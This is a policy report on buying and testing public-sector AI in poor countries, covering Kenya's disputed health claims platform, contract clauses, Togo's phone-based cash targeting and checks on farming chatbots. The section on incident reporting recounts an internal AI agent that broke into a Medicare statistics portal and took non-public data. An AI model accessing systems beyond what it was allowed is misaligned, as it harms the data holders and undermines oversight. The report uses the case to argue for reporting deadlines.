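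The judge suspended the declaration for 120 days, so hospitals will keep paying until about late March 2027. By then the government must consult the people affected and publish a statement explaining how it calculated the charge. If it doesn't put a lawful fee in place, the existing one lapses. State bodies must also send the court monthly progress reports.

The court did not order refunds, reasoning that hospitals had received a service in return and that the regulations had seemed valid when the government collected the money. It also did not hold any official personally liable, because the petitioners had not proved a loss from unlawful spending. It declined to write wider guidelines for how government institutions deal with citizens.

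The reported orders leave the contract in place. They don't settle who owns the software, whether the state may build a replacement, or who can see the records, though the petitioners had raised concerns about patient data. A 2 percent fee could therefore be lawful after proper consultation, even with every clause that worried the auditor still in force.

Nyakundi granted the suspension because the platform processes about 26,000 claims a day, and cutting off its funding at once could have hurt hospitals and patients. This matters for anyone drafting a contract, because courts will hesitate to stop a system that nobody can do without, even when they find something unlawful about it. At that rate, hospitals will submit about 3.1 million claims during the 120 days. If the average claim were 10,000 shillings (an invented figure), hospitals would pay 624 million shillings in fees.

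In August the same judge had refused an earlier request for a halt because the surgeon and fellow campaigners who brought the case had not included a sworn supporting statement, allAfrica reports. If the contract had let the ministry suspend a disputed charge by letter, the ministry could have done so without a court application.

### Logs, test data and the decision rule

The agency needs a copy of the logs in its own storage, because a right to request them is of little use once the vendor is in dispute or bankrupt. A workable clause requires the vendor to export the logs monthly in a common file format and lets the supreme audit institution collect the same file directly from the vendor.

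The portal and ledger of eCitizen, Kenya's government payments platform, differed so much from the government's revenue statements that auditors couldn't verify who had received 44.8 billion shillings, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Audit flags Sh44.8bn mystery on eCitizen, exposes weak controls and vendor grip*. Direct access for auditors matters because agencies also withhold records. In August 2026, Kenya's procurement regulator named 20 public bodies, including the country's main referral hospital, that had failed to hand over their files, allAfrica reports.

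Test data means cases for which someone has established the right answer. The vendor should hand over its own test cases and results, but the agency also needs a set the vendor has never seen, because a vendor can tune the system to pass cases it knows. Both the tests and the logs contain personal details, so the clause should also specify who may open them and when to delete them.

The right to publish the decision rule keeps a vendor from withholding the formula as a trade secret, which would leave families unable to challenge their scores. For an eligibility model, the rule consists of the variables, their weights and the cut-off. If an agency worries that people will hide a radio once they know it counts against them, it can publish the variables without the weights, show each family its own entries and give the full formula to auditors and courts. A chatbot has no such formula, so the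 agency would publish the chatbot's instructions, source documents and test results.

### Notice and retesting when the model changes

A local vendor often builds its service on a large developer's model. If the developer replaces that model in June, the results of a March test may no longer apply, even though the app looks the same to the nurse or farmer using it.

The contract should name the exact version in use and require, say, 30 days' notice before a change. The old version stays in service until the agency accepts the new one in writing. Urgent security repairs can go ahead at once, with a test afterwards. If the developer is retiring the old version anyway, the vendor should have to forward the developer's notice within a few days, so the agency doesn't learn of it in the last week.

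Retesting doesn't have to take much staff time. The vendor runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases, and officials examine only those where the outputs differ. If 60 cases differ and each takes a 20-minute phone call to check, the work takes 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000. This method can't find errors that both versions share, so the agency still needs its own test set.

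### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Australia has far more administrative capacity than most countries with these problems, yet it learned of a serious incident almost three months late. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

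OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, at least 29 days after recording the incident. It sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

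OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and it apologised for the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

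A rule that companies must report within 72 hours of discovering an incident would have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the email by about 26 days. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had found anything to report. A useful clause therefore sets one deadline for checking the logs and another for reporting what the checks find. With weekly checks and a 72-hour reporting limit, an agency would learn of any incident the checks caught within about ten days of it happening. If a faulty agent could pay out $10,000 a day, these deadlines would reduce the possible loss from $830,000 to about $100,000.

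The clause should also name a contact person and a phone number, with a deputy for weekends. It should list what counts as an incident, including a payment to the wrong group or an unexplained jump in refusals, because a vendor may otherwise report only security breaches.

No contract clause would have covered the Medicare case, because Australia hadn't bought the agent that broke in. Only a law can bind a company that has no contract with the agency. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it quickly. A smaller country could pass the same law but would find it harder to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there.

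### A named official and a manual fallback

The contract should name the post that can suspend the service, such as the director of benefits, and a deputy. If it gives this power only to "the government", a fault that appears on a Friday evening may continue because no one is sure who can act. The contract should require the vendor to stop the service within an hour of a phone call from either official, and the agency should owe no penalty if the alarm proves false. The agency should also control the passwords that connect the system to its registers and payments, so that it can cut the connection if the vendor doesn't answer.

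The official needs a rule for acting before the facts are clear. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, L the daily loss if a real fault continues and D the daily cost of a pause. Stopping makes sense when

p × L > D

If a fault would cost $10,000 a day and a pause $2,000, the official should stop the system once the chance of a fault exceeds 20 percent. Officials who expect blame for every hour of downtime will wait until they are nearly certain. It would help if the agency's own rules protected anyone who stops the system in good faith.

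An agency can realistically stop a system only if it has another way to do the work. A national audit, which Information Age covered before the Medicare incident, found that even Services Australia was not well placed to keep operating after a major cyber breach. At Kenya's volume of 26,000 claims a day, processing each claim by hand for five minutes would take 271 clerks. A more realistic fallback would be to pay each hospital an advance based on its recent claims and settle the difference later. The agency would need to keep an up-to-date list of hospitals and payments outside the vendor's system and rehearse the fallback at least once a year.

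### When the donor or the free support goes

Many services in poor countries depend on money that the ministry doesn't control. In January 2025 the US government ordered a halt to most foreign aid work, and later closed its aid agency, USAID. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, a US-funded service that forecasts food crises, went offline for months. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which many governments use in place of records they lack, lost their US funding. Neither program was a ministry's own AI system, but an agency that used the surveys to check an eligibility model would have lost its benchmark.

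A handover clause should give the ministry the data in an open format, the documentation, and either the source code or a licence to keep running the software. It should also transfer the web address, the text-message number and the account with the model developer, because losing any of these can stop the service overnight. The funder should set aside money for the transition at the start, while it still has a budget. If a chatbot costs $40,000 a month to run and the handover takes six months, the funder should set aside $240,000.

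New donors are paying for AI partly because older aid has shrunk. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) notes that earlier technology projects struggled once their initial funding ran out, and that overstretched health systems may not be able to afford AI's maintenance costs.

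The launch promised funding, technology and support, but these don't give a health ministry the power to inspect or stop a tool. The ministry needs a written agreement that covers the logs, changes to the model and what happens after 2028, and it should publish that agreement so that doctors and legislators can check it. This matters more when support is free, because the ministry has no payment to withhold. The best substitute is for the funder to make its next instalment conditional on the same terms.

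### Can a small state get these terms?

A small ministry may have almost no bargaining power. If its contract is worth $200,000 a year, a large developer can refuse to change its standard terms, and the ministry's only alternative may be to go without the service. Insisting on every clause could also drive away local vendors that can't afford the extra work.

Kenya's contract doesn't prove the point, however. The government had plenty of bargaining power because it was offering ten years of health contributions, but it gave up much of that power by approaching only one supplier. Holding a competition and publishing the required clauses in the tender would have cost little by comparison.

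Countries with less to spend can buy together. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines this way for decades through the Pan American Health Organization. Ten ministries with $200,000 each would have $2 million to spend together, and a $50,000 retest would cost each of them $5,000. AI services are harder to pool than vaccines because languages and benefit rules differ, and a fault in a shared system would affect all ten countries. The ministries could still share the contract terms and the testing team while each kept its own version of the system.

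Standard clauses help even a ministry that buys alone. European public buyers have published model clauses for AI contracts, and with a two-page version, an agency that has no technology lawyer would not have to start from the vendor's draft. Funders can also require such clauses in every project they support, and they have more influence over vendors than a single ministry does. However, they may care more about launching on time than about a fallback they will never have to use themselves.

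If the agency uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it can keep the tested version for as long as it likes because the developer cannot withdraw it. But someone has to run the servers and fix security flaws. If a local vendor does this, the agency still needs the clauses on logs, incidents and handover.

A ministry that can negotiate only three contract terms should probably ask for a regular copy of its data and logs, the right to stop using the system without penalty, and the freedom to build or buy a replacement. An honest vendor gives up little by agreeing to these, and without them the ministry can't use most other terms. If the vendor refuses, the ministry can still limit what it delegates. It might use the software to explain the rules to applicants but not to decide who gets paid.

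## Testing an eligibility model before launch

Before an eligibility model decides anything, an agency can estimate how many poor families the model will miss. The agency needs a survey that has measured what a few thousand households consume. Analysts build the model on some of these households, then test it on the rest and count how many poor households it misses.

### Building a proxy means test

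*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that cash transfers reached 1.36 billion people in 2020 and that many programmes choose recipients with a proxy means test. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues built such a test for Togo, following typical steps, in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

1. Interviewers visit a random sample of households and record what they consume. In Togo each interview took about three hours and covered more than 200 items.
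2. Analysts look for facts that are quick to check and that rise or fall with consumption, such as household size or the type of toilet. They kept 12 for Togo.
3. A regression gives each fact the weight that makes the predictions fit the surveyed households best. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, minimises the sum of the squared errors. Analysts usually predict the logarithm of consumption, so that each fact changes the estimate by a percentage.
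4. Staff put the short list of questions to every household that might qualify, add up the weights and compare the result with a cut-off.

Suppose the regression produced this invented formula for daily consumption per person in dollars:

ln(consumption) = 1.0 + 0.3 (if the roof is metal) + 0.1 (if there is a radio) − 0.1 × (number of people)

A family of six with a metal roof and no radio scores 0.7, which converts to e^0.7, or $2.01 a day. With a thatched roof it would score 0.4, or $1.49. If the cut-off is $1.90, the roof alone determines whether the family qualifies, even if they built it when they had more money.

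A shorter version, the Poverty Probability Index, has ten questions. Interviewers can score it by addition, as *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017) explains.

### Why the model overestimates the poor

R² is the share of the variation in consumption that a model explains. It was 48 percent for Togo's national test but only 17 percent for a version built for rural households alone.

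Let y be a household's true log consumption, ŷ the prediction and μ the average, which is the same for both. Ordinary least squares leaves errors (y − ŷ) that are uncorrelated with the predictions, because otherwise different weights would have fitted better. It follows that

Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ) = R² × Var(y)

Dividing by Var(y) gives the slope of the line that relates predictions to true values, and this slope is R². So among households whose true value is y, the average prediction is

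μ + R² × (y − μ)

The average prediction is only R² times as far from the mean as the true value is. This is exact if the relationship is a straight line and approximate if it isn't.

If a model has an R² of 0.5, its predictions for households one log unit below the mean will average only half a unit below it. The model therefore typically overestimates these households' consumption by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the mean corresponds to $2.50 a day, the typical prediction for a family living on $0.92 is $1.52. An insurance scheme meant to charge families 3 percent of their consumption would charge this one almost 5 percent. This is a risk with any model used to set premiums, as Kenya's is.

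VoxEU's *Informational constraints on antipoverty programmes* found that practitioners don't fully appreciate this flaw. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) found the same pattern in deep-learning models that predicted wealth from satellite images, so the flaw isn't confined to simple regressions.

An honest vendor can miss the problem. If it checks all the households whose consumption the model predicted to be $1.52, their true consumption will average about $1.52, and the model will look accurate. The overestimate appears only when the tester groups households by their true consumption. An agency should therefore ask for the average prediction for the poorest tenth of households in the survey.

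How much harm this does depends on how the programme selects households. If the cut-off is a sum of money, the overestimate pushes poor families over it. If the programme instead takes a fixed number of the lowest-ranked households, pulling every prediction towards the mean leaves their order unchanged. The mistakes then come from differences the predictions miss, as when two families have the same roof and number of children but one has a sick breadwinner.

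CERDI's *A very poor means test?* found that misreported consumption in the survey raised targeting errors by 10 to 34 percent when the programme used a fixed poverty line of $1.25 a day. The misreporting made little difference when the programme took the poorest 30 percent.

### Why more data may not cure it

Surveying more households makes the weights more precise, but the model still has no data on whether a household's breadwinner is sick. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, found that predictions from phone records improved quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed and slowly after that.

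New kinds of data can raise R², but not reliably. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the Bangladesh cash programme described earlier, a model given both phone records and proxy means test answers generally did no better than a model given only the better of the two.

Analysts can also change the loss function, the formula that sets how much each error counts when the model is trained. If overestimating a poor family's income counts for more than underestimating a rich family's, the model will predict lower incomes in doubtful cases. It will then identify more poor families but also admit more who aren't poor, so the agency has to decide how many families it would wrongly admit to avoid wrongly excluding one. Verme (2025) found in *Predicting Poverty* that the best model depended on the loss function and the poverty line.

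Another option is to stretch the predictions back out by dividing each one's distance from the mean by R². This corrects the average for the poor, but it also magnifies the errors for individual families and changes nobody's rank. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) offers a more refined correction, but it is meant for comparing groups, so it doesn't help an official decide about one household.

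The agency may gain more by changing how it uses the predictions. Yamin (2025), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, simulated programmes in nine African countries that pay each family according to its estimated shortfall. Treating the estimates as exact concentrates the money on the families with the largest predicted shortfalls, which partly reflect prediction error. A rule that allowed for this error spread the money more widely and reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget.

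A scheme that charges people according to their estimated consumption should use a few wide bands. Suppose log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.7 and the model's R² is 0.5. The model's errors then have a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.5, so a family's true consumption could plausibly be 2.6 times the estimate or a little over a third of it. That is too imprecise for ten narrow bands. Two or three would put fewer families in the wrong band, though each mistake would change a family's charge by more.

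The safest remedy is a low default charge. Everyone starts in the lowest band, and an official moves a household up only on firm evidence, such as a payslip. The treasury loses the extra that better-off households without such evidence would have paid. If 20,000 of these households pay $3 a month instead of $8, it loses $100,000 a month. A finance ministry can weigh that loss against the number of poor families it would otherwise overcharge.

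### Setting up the test

The test result depends heavily on what the agency compares the model with. Almost any model does better than a lottery, so the right comparison is the best alternative the agency could realistically use. This might be its existing list, a ranking made at village meetings, payments to everyone in the poorest districts, or a rule such as "all farm workers".

A model must be tested on households that were not used to build it, since a flexible model can partly memorise its training data. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues built their models on a random 75 percent of 5,006 surveyed households and tested them on the rest. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. Each test group contains about 260 poor households, which gives a margin of error of about six percentage points. An agency with a survey of this size shouldn't treat a two-point advantage as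 strong evidence that one method is better.

Analysts should then rank the test households and select only as many as the real budget allows. If 29 percent of people are poor and there is money for 10 percent, even a perfect model leaves out 66 percent of the poor (1 − 10/29). A model finds a larger share of the poor when the programme has more places, so a ministry that can pay 20 percent of households should reject an error rate that the vendor calculated for 40 percent.

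Everyone whom the model can't score counts as missed, so the Bangladesh researchers put households without phone records last in the queue for money.

A model can have a low average error rate and still serve one group badly, so the agency needs separate error rates by region, sex, disability and household size. The Poverty Probability Index was checked region by region because the same ten questions are used across a whole country. The test sample needs enough poor households from each group. By the earlier formula, 96 poor households give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, which is enough to reveal only a serious problem.

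### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo's Novissi programme began in April 2020 and paid people who had lost work in the COVID-19 lockdowns. The country had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth, so the government used a voter list that gave each person's home area and occupation. Informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital, dialled a number from any basic phone and entered their voter ID. Those who qualified received $20 to $22.50 a month by mobile money. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

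For the rural expansion that November, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. The researchers ranked the cantons using wealth estimates based on satellite images. A model trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries had estimated the wealth of each 2.4 by 2.4 kilometre square, and the researchers averaged the squares in each canton, giving more weight to those with more people.

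In September 2020, interviewers phoned 8,915 mobile subscribers and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers matched the answers to about a thousand measures of how each person used a phone, such as the number of contacts, calls at night and the places they called from. They used this data to train a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from phone use, then ranked millions of subscribers by its scores. The registrants ranked poorest received mobile money.

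The budget covered 29 percent of registrants, so Aiken and colleagues tested how well each method found the poorest 29 percent. They also simulated a nationwide programme. As in the Bangladesh example, each exclusion error in the table is also the share of recipients who aren't among the poorest 29 percent.

| Method | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error, nationwide |
|---|---|---|
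| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test (not possible in 2020) | not tested | 37% |
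| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

The researchers' main result is that the phone model cut exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with the geographic options. These are relative reductions. In the rural programme, the model cut the error rate from 67 to 53 percent, or 14 percentage points (a 21 percent reduction). Nationwide, it cut the rate from 52 to 50 percent, or 2 percentage points (a 4 percent reduction).

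A simple rule, paying only farm workers, did surprisingly well. It would have missed 59 percent of the rural target group, and nationwide it would have slightly outperformed the phone model. The government could have used this rule because the voter list already recorded occupations. Its actual occupational rule favoured informal workers, with the aim of helping people who had lost work, but it did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest.

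The rural figures are also limited because the phone survey was too short to measure consumption. "Poor" in that column means poor according to a proxy means test, so the 53 percent measures disagreement between two estimates.

### The people the error rates left out

Both columns of the table cover only people with phones. In 2018–19, 85 percent of Togolese households had a phone, but 33 percent of rural women owned one, compared with 71 percent of rural men. If 15 percent of poor households have no phone and the model finds half of the others, the exclusion error rises from 50 to 57.5 percent. The true error may be higher, because households that gave the surveyors no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for the rest.

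Aiken and colleagues checked the model for fairness. It was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and it didn't create significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic or religious groups. But the check covered only household heads whose phone records the model could score, so it couldn't detect the harm to women without phones.

Most of the losses came before the model was applied. About 40 percent of eligible people tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72 percent succeeded, after four attempts on average, and about 73 percent of these registrations could be matched to past phone records. If the three steps were independent, even a perfect model would have reached only 21 percent of eligible people (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.73). The steps overlap, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that a simpler phone menu and more radio advertising could have done as much for the poor as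 a better algorithm. A pre-launch test should therefore include a trial registration in a few villages.

### Deciding in advance what would stop the launch

Once a ministry has paid for a model and announced a date, almost any result will look good enough. Kenya, for instance, went ahead with its premium model despite warnings. The agency should write down its limits before anyone sees the results and publish them. For a cash programme, they might be:

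- The model's exclusion error is at least five points lower than that of the best alternative.
- No large group has an exclusion error more than ten points above the average.
- The survey behind the model is less than two years old.

These numbers are only illustrations. In Togo, among phone owners, the rural model beat the farm-worker rule by six points and would have passed the first test, while the nationwide version lost to that rule by two points and would have failed. The second limit would have stopped both versions if the agency had counted women without phones as missed.

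Aid must continue if the model is stopped, especially in an emergency, so the agency should name the method it will use if the model fails, such as paying everyone in the poorest cantons until it has found a way to register women without phones. Appeals can correct individual scores later, but they do not justify launching a model that has failed its test.

### What came after Novissi

The rural expansion enrolled 138,500 people, and the payments improved food security and mental health, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*. GiveDirectly has since adapted the method elsewhere. In Mzuzu, Malawi, a 2025 pilot reached 12,800 households in 3.5 months instead of nine and cut operating costs by 40 percent. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, GiveDirectly's phone-based tools supported payments to about 50,000 people. These figures show that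 the method is fast and cheap, but they don't measure how many poor households it missed.

Aiken and colleagues tested predictions from phone records in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, measured by possessions, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. For food security, it was only 0.04 to 0.17. Phone records are therefore much better at finding people who have been poor for years than people who have just run out of food, even though governments are most tempted to use them in a crisis.

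The models were also less accurate when everyone in the sample lived in similar conditions. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for the whole country but 0.32 to 0.37 for rural people alone. An agency can't assume that a good national result will hold in one poor province. Geographic methods are also less accurate there, so the phone model may still be the best choice.

Eligibility models become less accurate as they and their data age. When the Novissi researchers used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by five to seven points, nearly as much as the model had gained over geographic targeting. Proxy means tests also lose accuracy, by nine points a year according to an estimate cited in the Bangladesh study. If this applied to the share of poor households found, the Bangladesh test would go from finding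 52 percent of them to finding 34 percent after two years, about the same as a new phone model's 32 percent. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a proxy means test in Burkina Faso that was at first more accurate than community ranking but less accurate after a year.

**Changing behaviour to qualify.** Every test described so far used data from before people knew what would count. Once they know, a family may hide its radio or make calls from a second SIM card. A complicated model is harder to cheat than a rule such as "lowest phone spending", but its decisions are also harder to explain to people who are refused. Aiken and colleagues say it isn't obvious which method would be most affected. An agency can check for this after launch by visiting a random sample of recipients and comparing what they own with what they declared.

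The proxy means test in Bangladesh cost $1.25 for each household screened, and the median in other studies is $4. Screening one more household by phone records costs almost nothing. Aiken and colleagues therefore compared the methods on the same $5 million budget, counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer family. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test left $229 for each recipient after screening costs, and phone targeting left $236. The proxy means test still did more good, achieving 58.5 percent of the benefit of perfect targeting, compared with 45.1 percent for phone targeting.

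In Togo, where screening cost more and the phone model was more accurate, phone targeting did slightly better, at 68.1 percent compared with 65.7. If each interview costs $4, the Bangladesh figures favour phone targeting for budgets below $15 per household screened, and the Togo figures favour it below $51. Of 95 countries, 66 have social assistance budgets above both thresholds and 10 have budgets below both. The calculation assumes a single payment soon after screening. A programme that uses one round of interviews for several years spreads the cost, but its data become outdated.

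### Does the programme need a model at all?

Some critics would rather give a benefit to everyone, or to everyone in a category such as children or people over 65. Nicholas Freeland, a consultant on social protection, calls proxy means testing "administratively costly, morally reprehensible and socially divisive".

Defenders of targeting reply that budgets are fixed. Rural Novissi had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants, enough to pay everyone $26 or to pay 29 percent of them $89 each. The Novissi researchers calculated that every targeting method they tested beat paying everyone, if the programme chose the right number of recipients. Their formula gives a dollar eight times as much weight when it goes to someone who consumes half as much. The advantage of targeting is smaller for people who would give less extra weight to poorer recipients.

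The evidence on error gives some support to both targeted and universal payments. With the phone model, 47 percent of the money would go to the poorest 29 percent of people, compared with 29 percent under equal payments. A universal scheme would need a budget 62 percent larger to give that group the same total. Some critics of targeting expect voters to support a larger budget for a benefit they receive themselves, though a finance minister can't count on that during a crisis. However, the phone model would give nothing to 53 percent of the poorest group. Basic proxy means tests are often worse, with an average exclusion error of about 72 percent in the nine African countries Yamin discusses.

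The complaint about administrative cost is weaker, at least for screening. The proxy means test took 3.6 percent of the budget in Bangladesh and would have taken about 6 percent in Togo. At $4 per interview and Bangladesh's accuracy, the test delivers more money to the poor than equal payments whenever the budget exceeds about $7 per household screened. This excludes the cost of handling complaints and repeating the survey, as well as people's time, which would add about 9 percent to the cost of screening.

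Social division is harder to express in money. Yamin cites research by Cameron and Shah in Indonesia, which found more crime and less participation in community groups in places where more cash had gone to ineligible households. In Bangladesh, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call selection by a village meeting fair than selection by phone data, although the meetings were less accurate. The comparison is rough, because people received very different sums under the two methods and nobody had explained the phone method properly. A survey in Niger found the opposite preference, with people more likely to regard a proxy means test as legitimate.

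Paying benefits to everyone in a category removes the need for a model, but the choice of category still needs to be tested. Of Togo's two occupational rules, one beat the phone model nationwide and the other did worse than a lottery, though both look equally reasonable on paper. The same survey can test a child grant or a pension.

The case for a model is weakest where most people are poor. In Novissi's 100 cantons, an estimated 76 percent of phone users lived on less than $1.90 a day. If the aim had been to help everyone below that line, equal payments to all phone users would have sent only 24 percent of the money to people above it, and even a perfect, free model couldn't have saved more. A ministry that can't afford a test survey has another reason to pay by age or area, since both are easy to check.

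## Checking the answers of a farming chatbot

A farming chatbot writes a new answer to each question, and often only someone who knows the crop can tell whether the answer is right. Agronomists therefore have to keep checking its answers for as long as the service runs. By contrast, an agency can test an eligibility model against a household survey, because the model gives every household a score.

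A single bad answer can be expensive for a farmer. Manorama News (2026) reports that a farmer in China lost about 25 acres of sesame after following a chatbot's wrong advice.

### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Suppose a farmer in the Indian state of Bihar asks a chatbot aloud, in Hindi, how to treat a wheat disease. The question typically goes through five stages. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* describes much the same design in five pilot services in Kenya and Bihar.

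1. Speech recognition software turns the recording into text.
2. Translation software puts the text into a language the system handles well, often English.
3. A search program finds relevant passages in a library of approved documents. It may also fetch the weather or market prices.
4. A language model writes an answer from those passages.
5. The software translates the answer into Hindi and reads it aloud.

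The system makes the library searchable by cutting each document into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the system can convert the question in the same way and pick the passages with the closest numbers. Engineers call this combination of searching for passages and writing an answer from them "retrieval-augmented generation".

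The library that Digital Green's Farmer.Chat chatbot used for Kenyan dairy farmers included training manuals, a guide to climate-smart practices and a table of banned products (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, *Farmer.Chat*, 2024).

Mistakes at each stage carry over to the next. If every stage handles 95 percent of questions correctly and the errors are independent, only 77 percent of questions are handled correctly at all five stages (0.95⁵).

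Speech recognition may be much less than 95 percent accurate. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi, 2026) compared ten systems on 10,934 recordings of farmers and extension workers using Farmer.Chat. It counted the words each system replaced, dropped or added, as a share of the words spoken. The lowest error rate was 16.2 percent in Hindi, 33.2 percent in Telugu and 35.1 percent in Odia.

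Some of these errors are harmless. In Hindi, the systems often swapped *makka* for *makai*, but both mean maize. Other errors change the question's meaning, as when *gehun* (wheat) became *gaon* (village), or *ekad* (acre) became *ek* (one).

The researchers therefore also calculated a weighted error rate, in which the name of a crop or pest counts four times as much as an ordinary word. A ten-word question with two such names has a total weight of 16, so getting the crop wrong gives an ordinary error rate of 10 percent but a weighted rate of 25 percent (4 ÷ 16).

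The choice of measure changes which product an agency would buy. Google's speech-to-text service had the lowest ordinary error rate in Hindi, but its weighted error rate was 24.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher ordinary rate, 18.5 percent, but a weighted rate of 13.3 percent.

A language model then rated whether the transcripts were good enough to lead to the right advice. It judged 37 percent of the Hindi transcripts inadequate, compared with 27 percent for Telugu and 50 percent for Odia. Nobody checked these ratings against human experts, and Telugu oddly did better than Hindi despite having twice the word errors. But if the Hindi figure is right and the other four stages each work 95 percent of the time, only about 52 percent of spoken questions would be handled correctly at all five stages.

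The recordings date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer systems probably do better. Training on local speech can also help. Crop2Cash, which runs a voice service for African farmers, raised its accuracy on accented speech from 35 percent to over 90 percent within a year, according to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme.

Much of the trouble came from other people talking nearby, since farmers often ask questions in a group. When Gemini's software separated the voices and kept only the main speaker, its Hindi error rate fell from 53.5 to 18.5 percent.

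Some safeguards don't require better software. Farmer.Chat had new users choose their crop from a list before asking anything, which prevents the worst confusion. A chatbot can also repeat the crop, pest and field size, and wait for the farmer to confirm them.

Translations need a separate check with farmers, who may have a local name for a pest that isn't in any dictionary. The non-profit PxD uses software to translate its rice advice into Kannada and send it as voice calls. It tested the advice with groups of farmers and then adjusted the farming terms. Babu and Ramadugo (2026), in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*, likewise found that local vocabulary was key to building a Telugu voice adviser.

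### Doses and banned products

Advice that is right for one crop can ruin another. According to a user survey, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a Kenyan farmer asked Farmer.Chat how to kill the weeds in a field of Napier grass without harming the grass. The chatbot suggested 2,4-D, a weedkiller that attacks broadleaf plants and spares grasses. The same advice could kill a field of beans, which are broadleaf plants.

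Confusing units causes similar trouble. A hectare is about 2.5 acres, so a farmer who hears "60 kg per hectare" as "60 kg per acre" will apply about two and a half times the recommended amount of fertiliser.

A chatbot that draws on a library of approved documents can still recommend a banned pesticide, because its search may find an old manual that recommends the product and miss the separate table that bans it. Before the farmer receives an answer, the software should therefore check every product name in it against a current list of banned products that includes their brand names.

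*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a system for Ghana that builds national pesticide policy into its answers. The evaluation measures how many answers comply with the policy and how many are useful. An agency needs both figures, because a chatbot that refused every question would comply perfectly without being useful.

Software can check doses too. *KrishokTech* (2026) describes a Bengali farming chatbot that compares each dose with the retrieved passages and a permitted range. When its developers inserted 118 wrong doses, the check missed four, or 3.4 percent, though with so few tests the true miss rate could be around 8 percent.

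For the riskiest questions, the chatbot should have less freedom in what it writes. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes that the chatbot cite the product label or official guidance, never recommend an off-label dose or an unclear mixture, and pass difficult cases to a person. An agency could go further and have the chatbot read out a prewritten answer for each of the most common pesticide questions. Agronomists would then check each answer once, and again only when the rules change.

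### A review that four agronomists can run

Digital Green has published the procedure its experts in Bihar use to review answers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the procedure was mainly meant to produce training data. An agency could monitor a live service in much the same way. The team's four reviewers had five to ten years' experience.

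1. Software groups similar questions. About 20 percent of question types account for 70 percent of the traffic, and reviewers give priority to these. They also prioritise unusual topics, answers in which the model had low confidence and anything a reviewer flagged earlier.
2. A reviewer scores each answer from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and fit with local conditions, then corrects it.
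3. A second reviewer independently scores 20 percent of the answers. If the two differ by more than one point on any scale, a senior agronomist decides.
4. Answers that the team has already scored make up 10 percent of the queue. If the new scores differ from the old ones, the reviewers' standards may have drifted.
5. The team excludes any answer that recommends a banned pesticide, omits a required safety instruction or contains gender-insensitive content.

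The last rule keeps dangerous answers out of the training data, but it doesn't stop the live chatbot from giving them. An agency that adopts the rule should apply it to the live service too, so that a single dangerous answer leads to a correction the same day. An average score would hide the danger, because an answer rated 1 for safety and 5 on the other four scales still averages 4.2.

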